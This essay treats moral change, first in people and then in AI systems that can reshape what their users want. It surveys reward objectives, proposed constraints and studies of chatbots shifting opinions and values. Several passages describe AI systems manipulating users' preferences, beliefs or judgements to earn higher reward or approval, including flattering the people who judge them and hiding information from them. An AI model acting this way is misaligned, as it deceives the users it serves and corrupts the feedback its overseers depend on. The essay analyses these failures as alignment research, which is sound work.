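People can sometimes guess how others will later judge their decisions. A chicken farmer, for example, might expect that in fifty years most people will regard her farm with horror. Danaher and Hopster (2022), in *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions*, distinguish eight responses to the prospect of such a change. They examine how the responses depend on people's certainty about the future and assumptions about ethics, and whether each response concerns action or belief, but they do not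 defend any of them.

The farmer could respond by closing her farm now and adopting the standard she expects to win. In *Axiological Futurism*, a paper on how values may change, Danaher notes that some American judges have reasoned this way, deciding cases partly out of a desire to be on the "right side of history". She might instead campaign against the change. Danaher points out that people who are convinced that present morals are correct have good reason to anticipate changes, so that they can guard against them. Or she might only avoid commitments that are hard to reverse, for instance by renting sheds instead of building them.

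Another kind of response affects only her confidence. She could keep farming but hold her opinion less firmly and study the arguments against it. She could also become less sure of her moral views in general, since a revolution might overturn one she has never thought to question.

She could also change nothing. She may think nobody can predict morals fifty years ahead, or she may accept the prediction but deny that it gives her any reason to act, as Hansson's present-values rule implies.

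How much a decision-maker knows about future moral standards limits how she can sensibly respond to them. She can adopt or resist a standard only if she knows roughly what it will be. She needs to know less to lose some confidence in her own beliefs, because it is enough to expect that people will reject some of them, without knowing which. Most of us are in this vaguer position about most moral questions. Danaher does not think anyone can forecast values precisely, and recommends working out a range of possible futures to plan for.

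### The argument from moral progress

The case for closing the farm rests largely on history. For a very long time, most societies regarded slaves and women as morally inferior to men who owned property. Hardly anyone now defends that view, and most people regard its decline as progress. If morals have generally improved, later people have probably known better than earlier ones, and future people will probably know better than we do. So when we can predict that they will reject one of our views, that view is probably mistaken.

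One problem is that we measure moral progress by the standards that prevailed. Imagine a society whose attitude to some question moves one step left or right at random in each generation. Its attitude k generations ago was typically about √k steps from today's, so it was about two steps away four generations ago and three steps away nine generations ago. People who take today's attitude to be correct will see their ancestors as gradually approaching the truth, even though the changes were random.

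If attitudes change at random and today's attitude is correct, the next change must lead away from it. Anyone who measures progress only by present standards must count a future revolution against those standards as a decline, so progress measured this way gives no reason to defer to later generations.

The argument for deferring to later moral standards needs a measure of progress that does not depend on which side won. One such measure is factual accuracy. Defenders of slavery claimed that enslaved people were content and could not govern themselves, and they could have discovered that both claims were false. Another is consistency. Many of these defenders demanded for themselves the liberty they denied to others. By these measures, the abolition of slavery was moral progress and not just a change in values.

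But the example also weakens the case for deferring to the future. Enslaved people already knew that slavery was wrong, and enslavers could have learned more by listening to them than by predicting the opinions of later generations. Chickens cannot argue their case, but the farmer can study how they live and what causes them pain, which is probably what her future critics would tell her to do.

### Why values might converge

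The philosopher Michael Huemer points out that over several centuries, many societies have moved in the same broadly liberal direction, away from slavery and torture and toward treating people as equals. Random drift would be unlikely to take them all the same way. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people have gradually discovered moral truths that do not depend on anyone's opinion.

Hopster replies that there are better explanations. Countries have developed similar technologies and economies, and people absorb the values of the society they grow up in. They also learn from historical disasters and notice inconsistencies in their own views. As societies have become more connected, they have needed norms that help strangers cooperate. None of this requires moral truths that exist independently of what people think.

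Hopster's explanations seem at least as good as Huemer's, but some of them still support limited deference to later standards. People probably think better after learning from a disaster or noticing an inconsistency, whether or not independent moral truths exist, but they may not think better after absorbing the values of a richer society.

Changes in moral standards are especially hard to interpret when they have economic causes. If companies learn to grow cheap chicken meat without chickens, people may come to condemn the old farms because doing so no longer requires any sacrifice. That may be a reason to discount their opinion, but people who profit from a practice are poor judges of it, and those who no longer need it may see it more honestly.

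### When two sides share no standard

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists on opposite sides of a scientific revolution can disagree about which problems matter and what would solve them. A moral revolution may similarly change what people count as a good argument. A gentleman in 1750 might think he had to fight a duel over an insult because a man who refused was contemptible. A modern critic thinks it absurd to risk death over an insult, and the gentleman would conclude that the critic has no sense of honor. If he could predict our opinion, he would think we had forgotten something important, not that we were better informed.

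People can come to understand an outlook they do not share. Danaher compares this to a historian working out what it was like to believe in phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning objects. But understanding an outlook is not a reason to adopt it. Chemists gave up phlogiston partly because metals gain weight when they burn, which the theory struggled to explain, and it is much less clear what the equivalent test would be for a moral value such as honor.

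The two sides usually have something in common, though. Most duellists were Christians who already believed that killing was a sin, and their critics often reminded them of it. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that the arguments against duelling were familiar long before the practice ended, and that it ended when fighting a duel stopped bringing a man honor. If he is right, later people rejected duelling because accepting an old argument no longer hurt their reputations, not because they reasoned better than its early critics. The gentleman could have seen the force of that argument in his own time.

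### Better reflection or just a later date

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wants to find an ethics that people will not look back on with horror. He is interested in how views would change if people reflected better, for instance by learning more and reasoning more carefully. He does not mean an ethics that matches whatever people happen to believe later, because values can get worse.

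A rule of deferring to later people is unclear unless it specifies which later people, as the history of eugenics shows. Someone in 1900 who correctly predicted educated American opinion in 1925 would have foreseen growing support for sterilizing people considered unfit to have children. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed it. Someone who correctly predicted opinion in 2000 would have foreseen opposition instead. If the rule is to defer to those who have reflected best, it no longer matters when they lived.

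Karnofsky's distinction also applies to Ana's decision about her father. If she expects her neighbors to stop blaming her for leaving him, she should ask why they will have changed their minds. They may have found that people in good nursing homes are less lonely than people whose exhausted children look after them, which would be relevant to what she owes him. But perhaps so many of them will have left their own parents that they could not blame Ana without blaming themselves. She could then learn nothing from their forgiveness about whether she may leave.

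However, someone has to decide what counts as better reflection, and the people deciding now will use their own standards. The philosopher Regina Rini is uneasy about present people trying to steer the morality of the future. A generation that feels sure where reflection leads might design its schools and laws so that its descendants end up there, then cite their expected agreement as evidence that it was right. That agreement would prove as little as the old clown's gratitude to his father, because the generation would have brought it about itself.

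A prediction can have a similar effect even if nobody intends it. If enough people give up chicken because they believe that people will later condemn eating it, their belief may make the prediction come true. Danaher accepts that predictions about values can be self-fulfilling, but replies that every study of the future has this problem.

Karnofsky and Rini do not necessarily disagree. People can use the idea of better reflection to correct their own views without trying to fix anyone else's. But every generation educates the next, so people today cannot avoid influencing the future altogether. They can at least teach children the best arguments against their own beliefs. This reduces the risk of lock-in, where later people can't easily correct a mistake, and makes any later agreement more informative.

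### Deference with and without moral facts

Moral realists think there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion, while anti-realists deny this. It may seem that realists should defer to later people and anti-realists should not, but both can go either way:

| | For deference | Against deference |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | Later people have had longer to discover the facts | The facts are the same at every date, and mistakes can spread as easily as discoveries |
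| Anti-realist | People may want their values to survive better reflection, and later people may have done more of it | Later people just have different attitudes, which need not matter to anyone now |

Realists who favor deference have to show both that moral facts exist and that opinions tend to move toward them. Huemer and Hopster disagree about the second claim. A realist who thinks that people mostly adopt the morals that suit their economy has little reason to trust the morals of a later economy.

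Anti-realists who favor deference have a different problem. Suppose the farmer thinks that the right values for her are those she would hold after careful reflection. Later people's opinions can help her work out what those are, but only if those people began with values similar to hers. If they began with very different ones, even perfect reflection might lead them to values she would never have reached. Realists can still treat their opinions as independent evidence about the same moral facts, but for an anti-realist those opinions may show only what later people value.

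An anti-realist might still want to give later people a say because they will have to live with the results. That is a good reason to consider their interests, for example by not leaving them a leaking tank of toxic waste, but present decision-makers can do so without treating later moral opinions as better than their own.

For the farmer, the dispute between realists and anti-realists probably matters less than the reasons people will have for condemning her. If they will object to how the birds suffer, she can inspect the sheds today. If what she finds convinces her, she no longer needs the prediction. If it does not, and she cannot think of any other reason for the change in values, the prediction should make her recheck her view, but it is hardly enough reason to close the farm.

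## Formal objectives for AI systems that change what people want

The chicken farmer can decide case by case how much a predicted change in values should count. Engineers who train an AI system usually have to be more explicit, because training requires some way of scoring what the system does. If the system can change the values of the people it serves, someone has to decide at which point in time those values should be used to score it.

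Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. But the assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up ordering fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, but the Alice who gave the instruction might be horrified.

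### A model in which the standards can change

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a series of steps. At each step, the world is in some state, which includes, for example, what is in Alice's fridge. The AI takes an action, which may change the state, and receives a reward, a number measuring how good that step was. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The horizon is the number of steps over which the AI adds up its rewards, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total.

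In the standard version of this model, the reward function that assigns the numbers never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's frame of mind, which they write as θ. An action can now change the world, θ or both, so a person may score the same step differently at different times.

θ covers beliefs and moods as well as values, because existing methods for learning what people want cannot reliably separate them. A change in θ may therefore reflect new standards or only new information. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change in the reward function, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate the two in practice.

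They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Ana's choice would be ambiguous for an AI adviser because she now prefers to stay but would prefer to go if she lived abroad.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he stays as he was, or goes back to it. He scores each step like this:

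| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob originally | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

If Bob scores events as they happen, his original self scores the first exposure to the material, because he changes only after that step. Over two steps, influencing him gives a total of −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone gives 10 + 10 = 20. Over three steps, the totals are −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 for influencing him and 30 for leaving him alone. An AI that maximizes these real-time scores will therefore leave Bob alone if it plans two steps ahead but influence him if it plans three.

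The alternatives are to score every step by Bob's initial standards or by the standards he has at the end:

| Standards used | Two steps: do nothing | Two steps: influence | Three steps: do nothing | Three steps: influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
| Real-time | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |

Judged by Bob's final standards, converting him scores higher than not converting him even over a single step, by 100 to 10. Bob will approve of whatever the AI does, but he will approve more strongly if it converts him.

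Initial standards seem clearly right here only because Bob was not yet a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences. Suppose he already was. By his initial standards, the AI should keep him that way, and if he recovered, it should draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, because while he was locked in, he would keep saying he wanted more conspiracy theories.

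A defender of real-time scores might say that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off converted. On this view, if his original self objected more strongly, he should have scored the first exposure far below −100, and lower still for a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two selves could keep making their scores more extreme forever.

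A second example is a more convincing reply. A person originally scores inaction 5 and influence 0, but once influenced, scores them 25 and 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction. Yet if each step is scored by the person's values at that step, three steps of inaction earn only 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI would go against the wishes of both versions because the influenced one gives higher scores.

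### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories.

Many people who would object to converting Bob would be happy for the AI to nudge Diana, although some would find it paternalistic. If those who accept only the nudge are right, no formula that uses only these numbers can give the right answer in both cases. This seems to me more damaging than any single bad result, because a better formula can't make up for relevant differences that are missing from the numbers, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true.

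Engineers could try to include those differences. But Carroll and colleagues doubt that engineers could list in advance everything that matters for a system people use in thousands of situations.

### Derek the poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and no longer want that life, which makes his ambition self-undermining.

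An AI that served Derek's initial wishes would turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him, although he would by then score each step at −10. It would have no reason to stop, because it ignores the standards of the later Derek, who is miserable. An AI that considers only someone's original wishes can still have a reason to change that person, because satisfying a wish sometimes means turning them into someone who no longer has it.

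Under final standards, the best policy is to push Derek into poetry at every step except the last, and then let him return to his old ambition. He then looks back with delight on all those years of poetry, though he hated them at the time. Real-time scores count his misery while he feels it, so the AI leaves him alone. That is a better result than either alternative gives, but the same scores led the AI to convert Bob.

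### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, R(θ, t) is the score that a person with standards θ gives to step t, and Σ sums the scores over all steps. The person's standards are θ<sub>0</sub> at the start, θ<sub>t</sub> at step t and θ<sub>H</sub> at the end. The AI uses the expected value of each sum because it cannot be certain what will happen.

| Objective | What the AI maximizes | Rationale | Main failure |
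|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ<sub>0</sub>, t) | An AI that ignores later standards should have no reason to change them | It can lock people in, or make them miserable for the sake of an old wish |
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θ<sub>t</sub>, t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | The AI gains by turning people into higher scorers |
| Final reward | Σ R(θ<sub>H</sub>, t) | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
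| Natural shifts | Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ<sub>t</sub> = θ without the AI) × R(θ, t) | People change anyway, so the AI should use the standards they would have developed without it | It gives up on helping people develop better standards, and can still lead to bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θ<sub>t</sub>, t), using only policies that leave the person's standards to develop as they would without the AI | This rules out influence altogether | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
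| Myopic reward | R(θ<sub>t</sub>, t) for the current step only | An AI that ignores the future gains nothing from future changes | Some harmful influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t) | One set of standards, θ*, is the right one | Someone has to choose θ*, and the AI may still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | No total: it requires Σ R(θ, t) to be at least as high as under inaction for every θ, and rules out a policy if another that passes is better for some θ and worse for none | No possible self should lose out because the AI exists | Often only inaction passes |

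Some common training methods resemble the first three objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Developers often train chatbots by having people compare finished answers, which resembles final reward. This can reward the chatbot for flattering its judges or hiding information from them. Learning someone's preferences once and optimizing for them from then on resembles initial reward. Carroll and colleagues admit that these comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions.

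The natural shifts objective would protect Bob, who would not have become a conspiracy theorist without the AI. It would not protect Derek, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet anyway, so the AI would still push him into becoming one. Under constrained real-time reward, the AI would leave both men alone. But that objective would also stop a tutor from giving a student a love of mathematics, or a therapy chatbot from helping someone out of destructive habits of thought. Such changes may be the main reason for having these systems.

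Privileged reward works well if θ* is well chosen. It is the natural choice for someone who thinks the right standards are those people would have if they knew more and thought more clearly, but nobody can ask such an ideal person for their scores. Even a good θ* does not prevent every bad result. If θ* were the ambition Derek started with, the AI would again make him a poet.

### How far ahead the AI looks

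A shorter horizon can prevent some harmful influence. An AI cannot learn a scheme that takes ten steps if it only plans for five, and influence may not increase its total reward within the horizon if the benefits come late. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of what happened to Bob for simple, predictable settings in which a person can change only once and cannot change back. If the changed person's long-run average score per step could be higher than any the AI could get from the unchanged person, an AI that maximizes real-time reward will always change the person, provided its horizon is long enough. This is because any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain continues at every later step.

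However, an AI with a short horizon can overlook later harms. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people lose trust in later recommendations, so an AI that considers only the next step would favor it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender system learn to addict its users.

As the horizon grows, influence can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile. In one of the paper's examples, inaction scores 1 per step, while influence scores −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, then 1 less at each later step. Influence has the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. It leads 10 to 6 after 6 steps but trails 15 to 16 after 16.

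It may also be unclear how far ahead a system is optimizing. A video site's recommendation system might choose each video by predicting how long the viewer's whole session will last. It makes only one choice at a time, but if engineers keep retraining it on the results, it can, under idealized conditions, learn the same policy as a system that plans ahead.

### Why every self's consent often permits only inaction

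ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) lets the AI influence someone only if every self that person could become would score the result at least as highly as inaction. This means no one has to decide whose standards are right. It also avoids adding or comparing different selves' scores, the step that caused the problem with the generous rater.

ParetoUD works for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI could persuade Taylor to become either one, and Taylor would then prefer that career to the other. But all the possible Taylors agree that staying undecided is worst, so ParetoUD allows the AI to encourage either career, though it does not determine which.

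Bob's original self scores every exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and every step of inaction at 10. Any policy with even a small chance of influencing him is worse than inaction by those scores. Every possible self has a veto, so the AI has to do nothing. The same happens whenever one possible self thinks that inaction is the best policy.

A more capable AI may face more vetoes. If it could turn Alice into a fitness fanatic, a monk or a glutton, each of these possible Alices could veto its plans for her, even if she would never have become any of them without its help. The vetoes also favor whatever would happen without the AI's intervention. If Ana will stay unless her AI adviser intervenes, it is not allowed to persuade her to go, because she currently rates going lower than staying. If her employer has instead arranged a transfer, so that she will go unless the adviser intervenes,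 it is not allowed to persuade her to stay, because the Ana who would live abroad rates staying 3 and going 8.

Inaction is not neutral between these selves, and it can be hard to define. A recommender system has to put something at the top of the page, and listing the newest posts first will also influence people.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They suggest, but have not proved, that there may be no straightforward solution. They tested the objectives on a few small examples and, as they acknowledge, used their own judgment about which results are desirable. The eight objectives do not include a weighted average of selves, like Pettigrew's. Their reward functions also cannot directly express a wish about how one's own standards should change, such as Old Person's wish not to become like New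 Person.

Still, the examples are enough to show that each objective can fail. The researchers also made the problem easier than it is in practice by assuming that the AI knows everyone's possible reward functions. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose standards count.

### Learning what one wants

Changes in what people want are easier to handle when people are finding out what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these cases from genuine value change. Someone who tries olives and discovers that she likes them has learned something about herself. An AI could aim at the preferences she would have if better informed, and her later self would be the better guide to those.

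When people's values genuinely change, whether through drift, a decision to care about something new or a transformation, their later preferences need not be better informed than their earlier ones, so an AI may have no better-informed set to aim for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI could average the preferences of a person's selves over time, but someone would have to choose the weights. They also worry that averaging treats a person as a collection of moments.

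Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that a general-purpose AI should aim to be a good assistant rather than to satisfy preferences. A good assistant is unsure what people want and doesn't pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard. It helps people choose for themselves, and may give their deeper values priority over a passing request. It lets people's values change in acceptable ways without manipulating them, and it considers others who aren't its users. Developers could train systems to meet such standards by asking people to judge how well the systems assist. They think some training already works roughly like this, because people who compare a chatbot's answers often judge whether the answers are helpful or harmless, not which they would personally enjoy.

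This clearly helps in Bob's case, because a good assistant would know without comparing his scores that it should not feed him falsehoods, however grateful he would later be. The proposal helps less with Alice. A good assistant might remind her why she gave the original instruction, but it would still have to decide whether to order the food if she insisted. The phrase "acceptable ways" also doesn't specify which changes of values are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to settle the standards for assistants collectively. That may be the best available procedure, but the values people hold when they set the standards would then determine how an assistant may change the values of everyone who uses it.

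### Endorsement as one constraint among several

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and try to limit how they do it. In their proposal, an AI tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, while respecting five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** The AI must not create too much conflict between a person's momentary wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values.
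- **Reflective endorsement.** The person must not be too dissatisfied when they look back at the end.
- **Bounded influence.** The AI may shift a person's preferences only so far and so fast.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The AI must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences.
- **Empowerment.** When the AI is unsure what a person wants, it should keep their options open.

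Reflective endorsement gives the person's final standards a limited role. Let τ be everything that happens and θ<sub>T</sub> the person's standards at the end. D(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>) measures how strongly the person would then prefer some other course that had been readily available, and the constraint is:

D(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>) ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designers are prepared to tolerate. Unlike the final-reward objective, the constraint gives the AI no credit for making someone more enthusiastic once it has met the limit.

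The constraint would not protect Bob by itself, because he has no complaints once he is converted. His endorsement is poor evidence that the AI treated him well, as is any approval that people would give whatever happened. But if the conspiracy theories are false, epistemic integrity forbids the AI from showing them to him. Combining the two requirements therefore works better in this case than any of Carroll and colleagues' objectives that rely on Bob's scores alone, because the scores don't reflect whether the theories are true.

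Derek's case is harder. If the AI makes him a poet, he will wish it hadn't, and if it leaves him alone, he will wish it had encouraged him. A low enough ε rules out both courses. The AI might still evade the constraint by making him a poet and letting him lapse just before the final review. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. That would make evasion harder, but Derek would still have no option he endorses.

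Alice is the hardest case for the constraints. If the assistant makes her care less about living a long time, her wants and values conflict less, so she is more coherent. She endorses the result, and she need not believe anything false about her diet. Only the limit on influence clearly blocks this change.

That limit compares Alice's preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention. At each step, the AI measures the distance between the two, which may not exceed a maximum. The sum of these distances must also stay within a budget. With a budget of 5, a shift of 0.5 uses it up in 10 steps, and a shift of 0.1 in 50. Any lasting change, however small or welcome, will eventually exhaust a fixed budget, so designers would have to enlarge the budget for systems that people use for years. They would also need different baselines for different purposes. Kanwal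 and Tran suggest that an AI tutor's influence might be compared with a human tutor's, and they warn that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone who is already addicted.

Kanwal and Tran criticize ParetoUD for leading to inaction, and their own proposal avoids this by allowing some influence that a possible self would reject. But designers then have to choose the budget, the baseline, the tolerances and how to measure them. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices are partly moral and that other constraints might be just as defensible. Their proposal is a sketch rather than a working system, and they have not tested it on people.

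Their model follows one person at a time, and they expect the problem to be harder when many users influence one another. An assistant could then change what Bob wants indirectly, by changing what his friends want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies alignment in a population. It criticizes assistants that aim to satisfy whatever preferences they currently infer, because both the user and society may change. It then examines how the strength of an AI's alignment interacts with a changing environment, differences between people and the pattern of their social connections.

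## Evidence that AI shapes values, and what it does to later judgement

Bob, Alice and Derek are invented, so their cases show how an AI system could change the people who judge it, but not how often that happens. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

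### Handing moral judgments to a chatbot

Sharma and colleagues consider a value judgment distorted if it is not true to the values the person actually holds. In their example, someone who thinks a forest matters has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear it, and an AI assistant pressures them, without their noticing, into putting economic needs first. The definition works well when the person already has settled values. It is harder to apply if they had never weighed forests against jobs, or if the assistant just gave them a good argument. Like many theories of autonomy, the definition depends on how the change came about.

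A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are. The researchers therefore mostly measured the potential for distortion, which they think arises when people hand their moral judgments over to the AI. They rated a conversation as moderate if, for example, the user asked Claude to say whether they were a good person, and as severe if the user systematically relied on Claude to tell right from wrong. They rated the potential for false beliefs and for actions against the user's values in a similar way. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

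| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, 1 in 2,100 is about 48,000. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About 8% of these had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of conversations about software.

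In the severe cases, Claude told people that their partners were "toxic" or "narcissistic" and that they should leave the relationship. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and seldom argued with them. But people can ask for a moral opinion without giving up their own. A woman who asks whether she was wrong to lie to her sister may get a sensible answer and agree with it for her own reasons. The ratings are also rough, because a version of Claude assigned them. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a weak test on a scale with only four levels, from none to severe.

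### Who approved and who regretted it

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Still, if users disliked being told what to value, these ratings should have been lower.

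Companies partly train chatbots on what people prefer, so users' approval of replies that take over their judgment could encourage more of them. To test this, the researchers had Claude write 32 possible replies to each of 360 artificial conversations. They then picked among the replies using a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies people will like. Picking by the model's scores made little difference to how often the chosen reply took over the user's judgment. This is mildly reassuring, but it also means the model did little to discourage such replies.

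In the main sample, the researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it at once, and some of these said, "It wasn't me." In another group of about 50, people had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and some had ended relationships or confronted the supposed plotters. Most still believed in the conspiracies and had no regrets.

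The people who regretted their messages had kept their old standards, so they could recognize that the messages did not represent them, and their later judgment was a useful check on the AI. The conversations had changed what the believers judged by, mainly their beliefs about the facts, so their later judgment was not a useful check.

The researchers found nobody in the main sample whose value judgments had clearly become distorted. But they could detect this only if the person said so in the same conversation, usually by expressing regret. Someone whose values had really changed would have nothing to regret, so the method would miss a real-life Bob and find only people on whom the influence had partly failed.

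Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over time, and they could not establish cause because they had no comparison group. The rate of potential distortion in rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They cannot tell whether it rose because Claude changed, its users changed, or people became more willing to discuss personal matters.

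### Changed opinions and changed values

Controlled experiments can establish cause. In one early example, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

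*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments with 2,582 people, on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. An AI suggested endings for some participants' sentences, with a consistent slant. Afterwards, these participants were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who had written without it, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even those who accepted none of the suggestions shifted towards the AI's view. A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent the shift. About three quarters of the people who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

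These people changed their opinions, but not necessarily their values. Psychologists generally use "values" to mean broader goals, such as security or helping others, that guide a person in many situations. One of the AI's suggestions was that the death penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Someone who had always cared about the Constitution could read this and turn against the death penalty without changing their values.

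Moral judgments of particular acts fall in between. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) tested advice about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice swayed people even when it came without an argument, which suggests they were not just responding to good reasons.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, checked whether such changes last. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings. It argued for leniency on acts they had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts they had rated below 5. For another four acts, they talked to a different chatbot about something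 unrelated to morality.

| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Unrelated conversation | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

People found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, so they probably did not notice that only one was trying to persuade them. However, the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to become milder the second time anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation, but ratings in the comparison condition started near the middle on average, so they had less room to drift. Only about half the participants had rated any act low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. Repeating the experiment with more people and a chatbot that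 sometimes pushed them toward the extremes would be useful.

The word "values" in the title is also too broad for the findings. People changed their ratings of the acts they had discussed, but their views on how severely to punish those acts changed little and inconsistently. The researchers did not test whether people had become more lenient about anything else.

A September 2026 experiment did measure values in the broader sense. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 Americans write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner would rather stay. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire about their values after each of three dilemmas. Before advising on the second, three quarters of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to help people think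 without recommending anything or promoting any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations.

After talking to a chatbot, people gave more weight to personal goals, relative to social ones, than they had before. This shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger, on a six-point scale, than among people who only read the text. It was similar for all three chatbots and came mainly from people rating success and status more highly. They did not report caring much less about others. Conversations took a few minutes longer than reading, so the extra time spent on the dilemma may explain some of the shift.

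The difference had almost vanished by the next dilemma, in a session that typically lasted half an hour. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, also found that advice changed people's choices only temporarily, and that they often returned to their original preferences when they heard a different view.

There is good evidence that AI can change opinions, and weaker evidence that it can change particular moral judgments for at least two weeks. These experiments provide no evidence that it can lastingly change someone's general values, but they tested only single conversations or short writing tasks, and many people now talk to chatbots every day. Even a brief intervention might have a lasting effect. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, without a chatbot, in which a 30-minute exercise had effects on people's values that researchers could still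 detect four weeks later.

Even a ten-minute shift in values can matter if the person makes a decision during it. Someone might accept the job in the other city while they value ambition more than usual, then judge the decision the next day by their usual values. Under Hansson's present-values rule, people should use the values they hold when they decide, but if a chatbot helps them deliberate, those values may differ from the ones they held an hour earlier or will hold an hour later.

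### From single users to a whole society

AI may influence even people who never use it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that text written with AI help changed readers' opinions more than text people wrote alone. The effect was strongest where the AI had most altered how the writer and their views came across.

AI's influence on people can also feed back into AI, because developers train AI systems on what people write and prefer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. The task didn't involve moral judgements, but people might pick up an AI's moral slant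 in the same way.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suspect a feedback loop in which AI systems learn people's beliefs, repeat them back as if they were independent confirmation, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation and data from real conversations, which deserve different amounts of trust.

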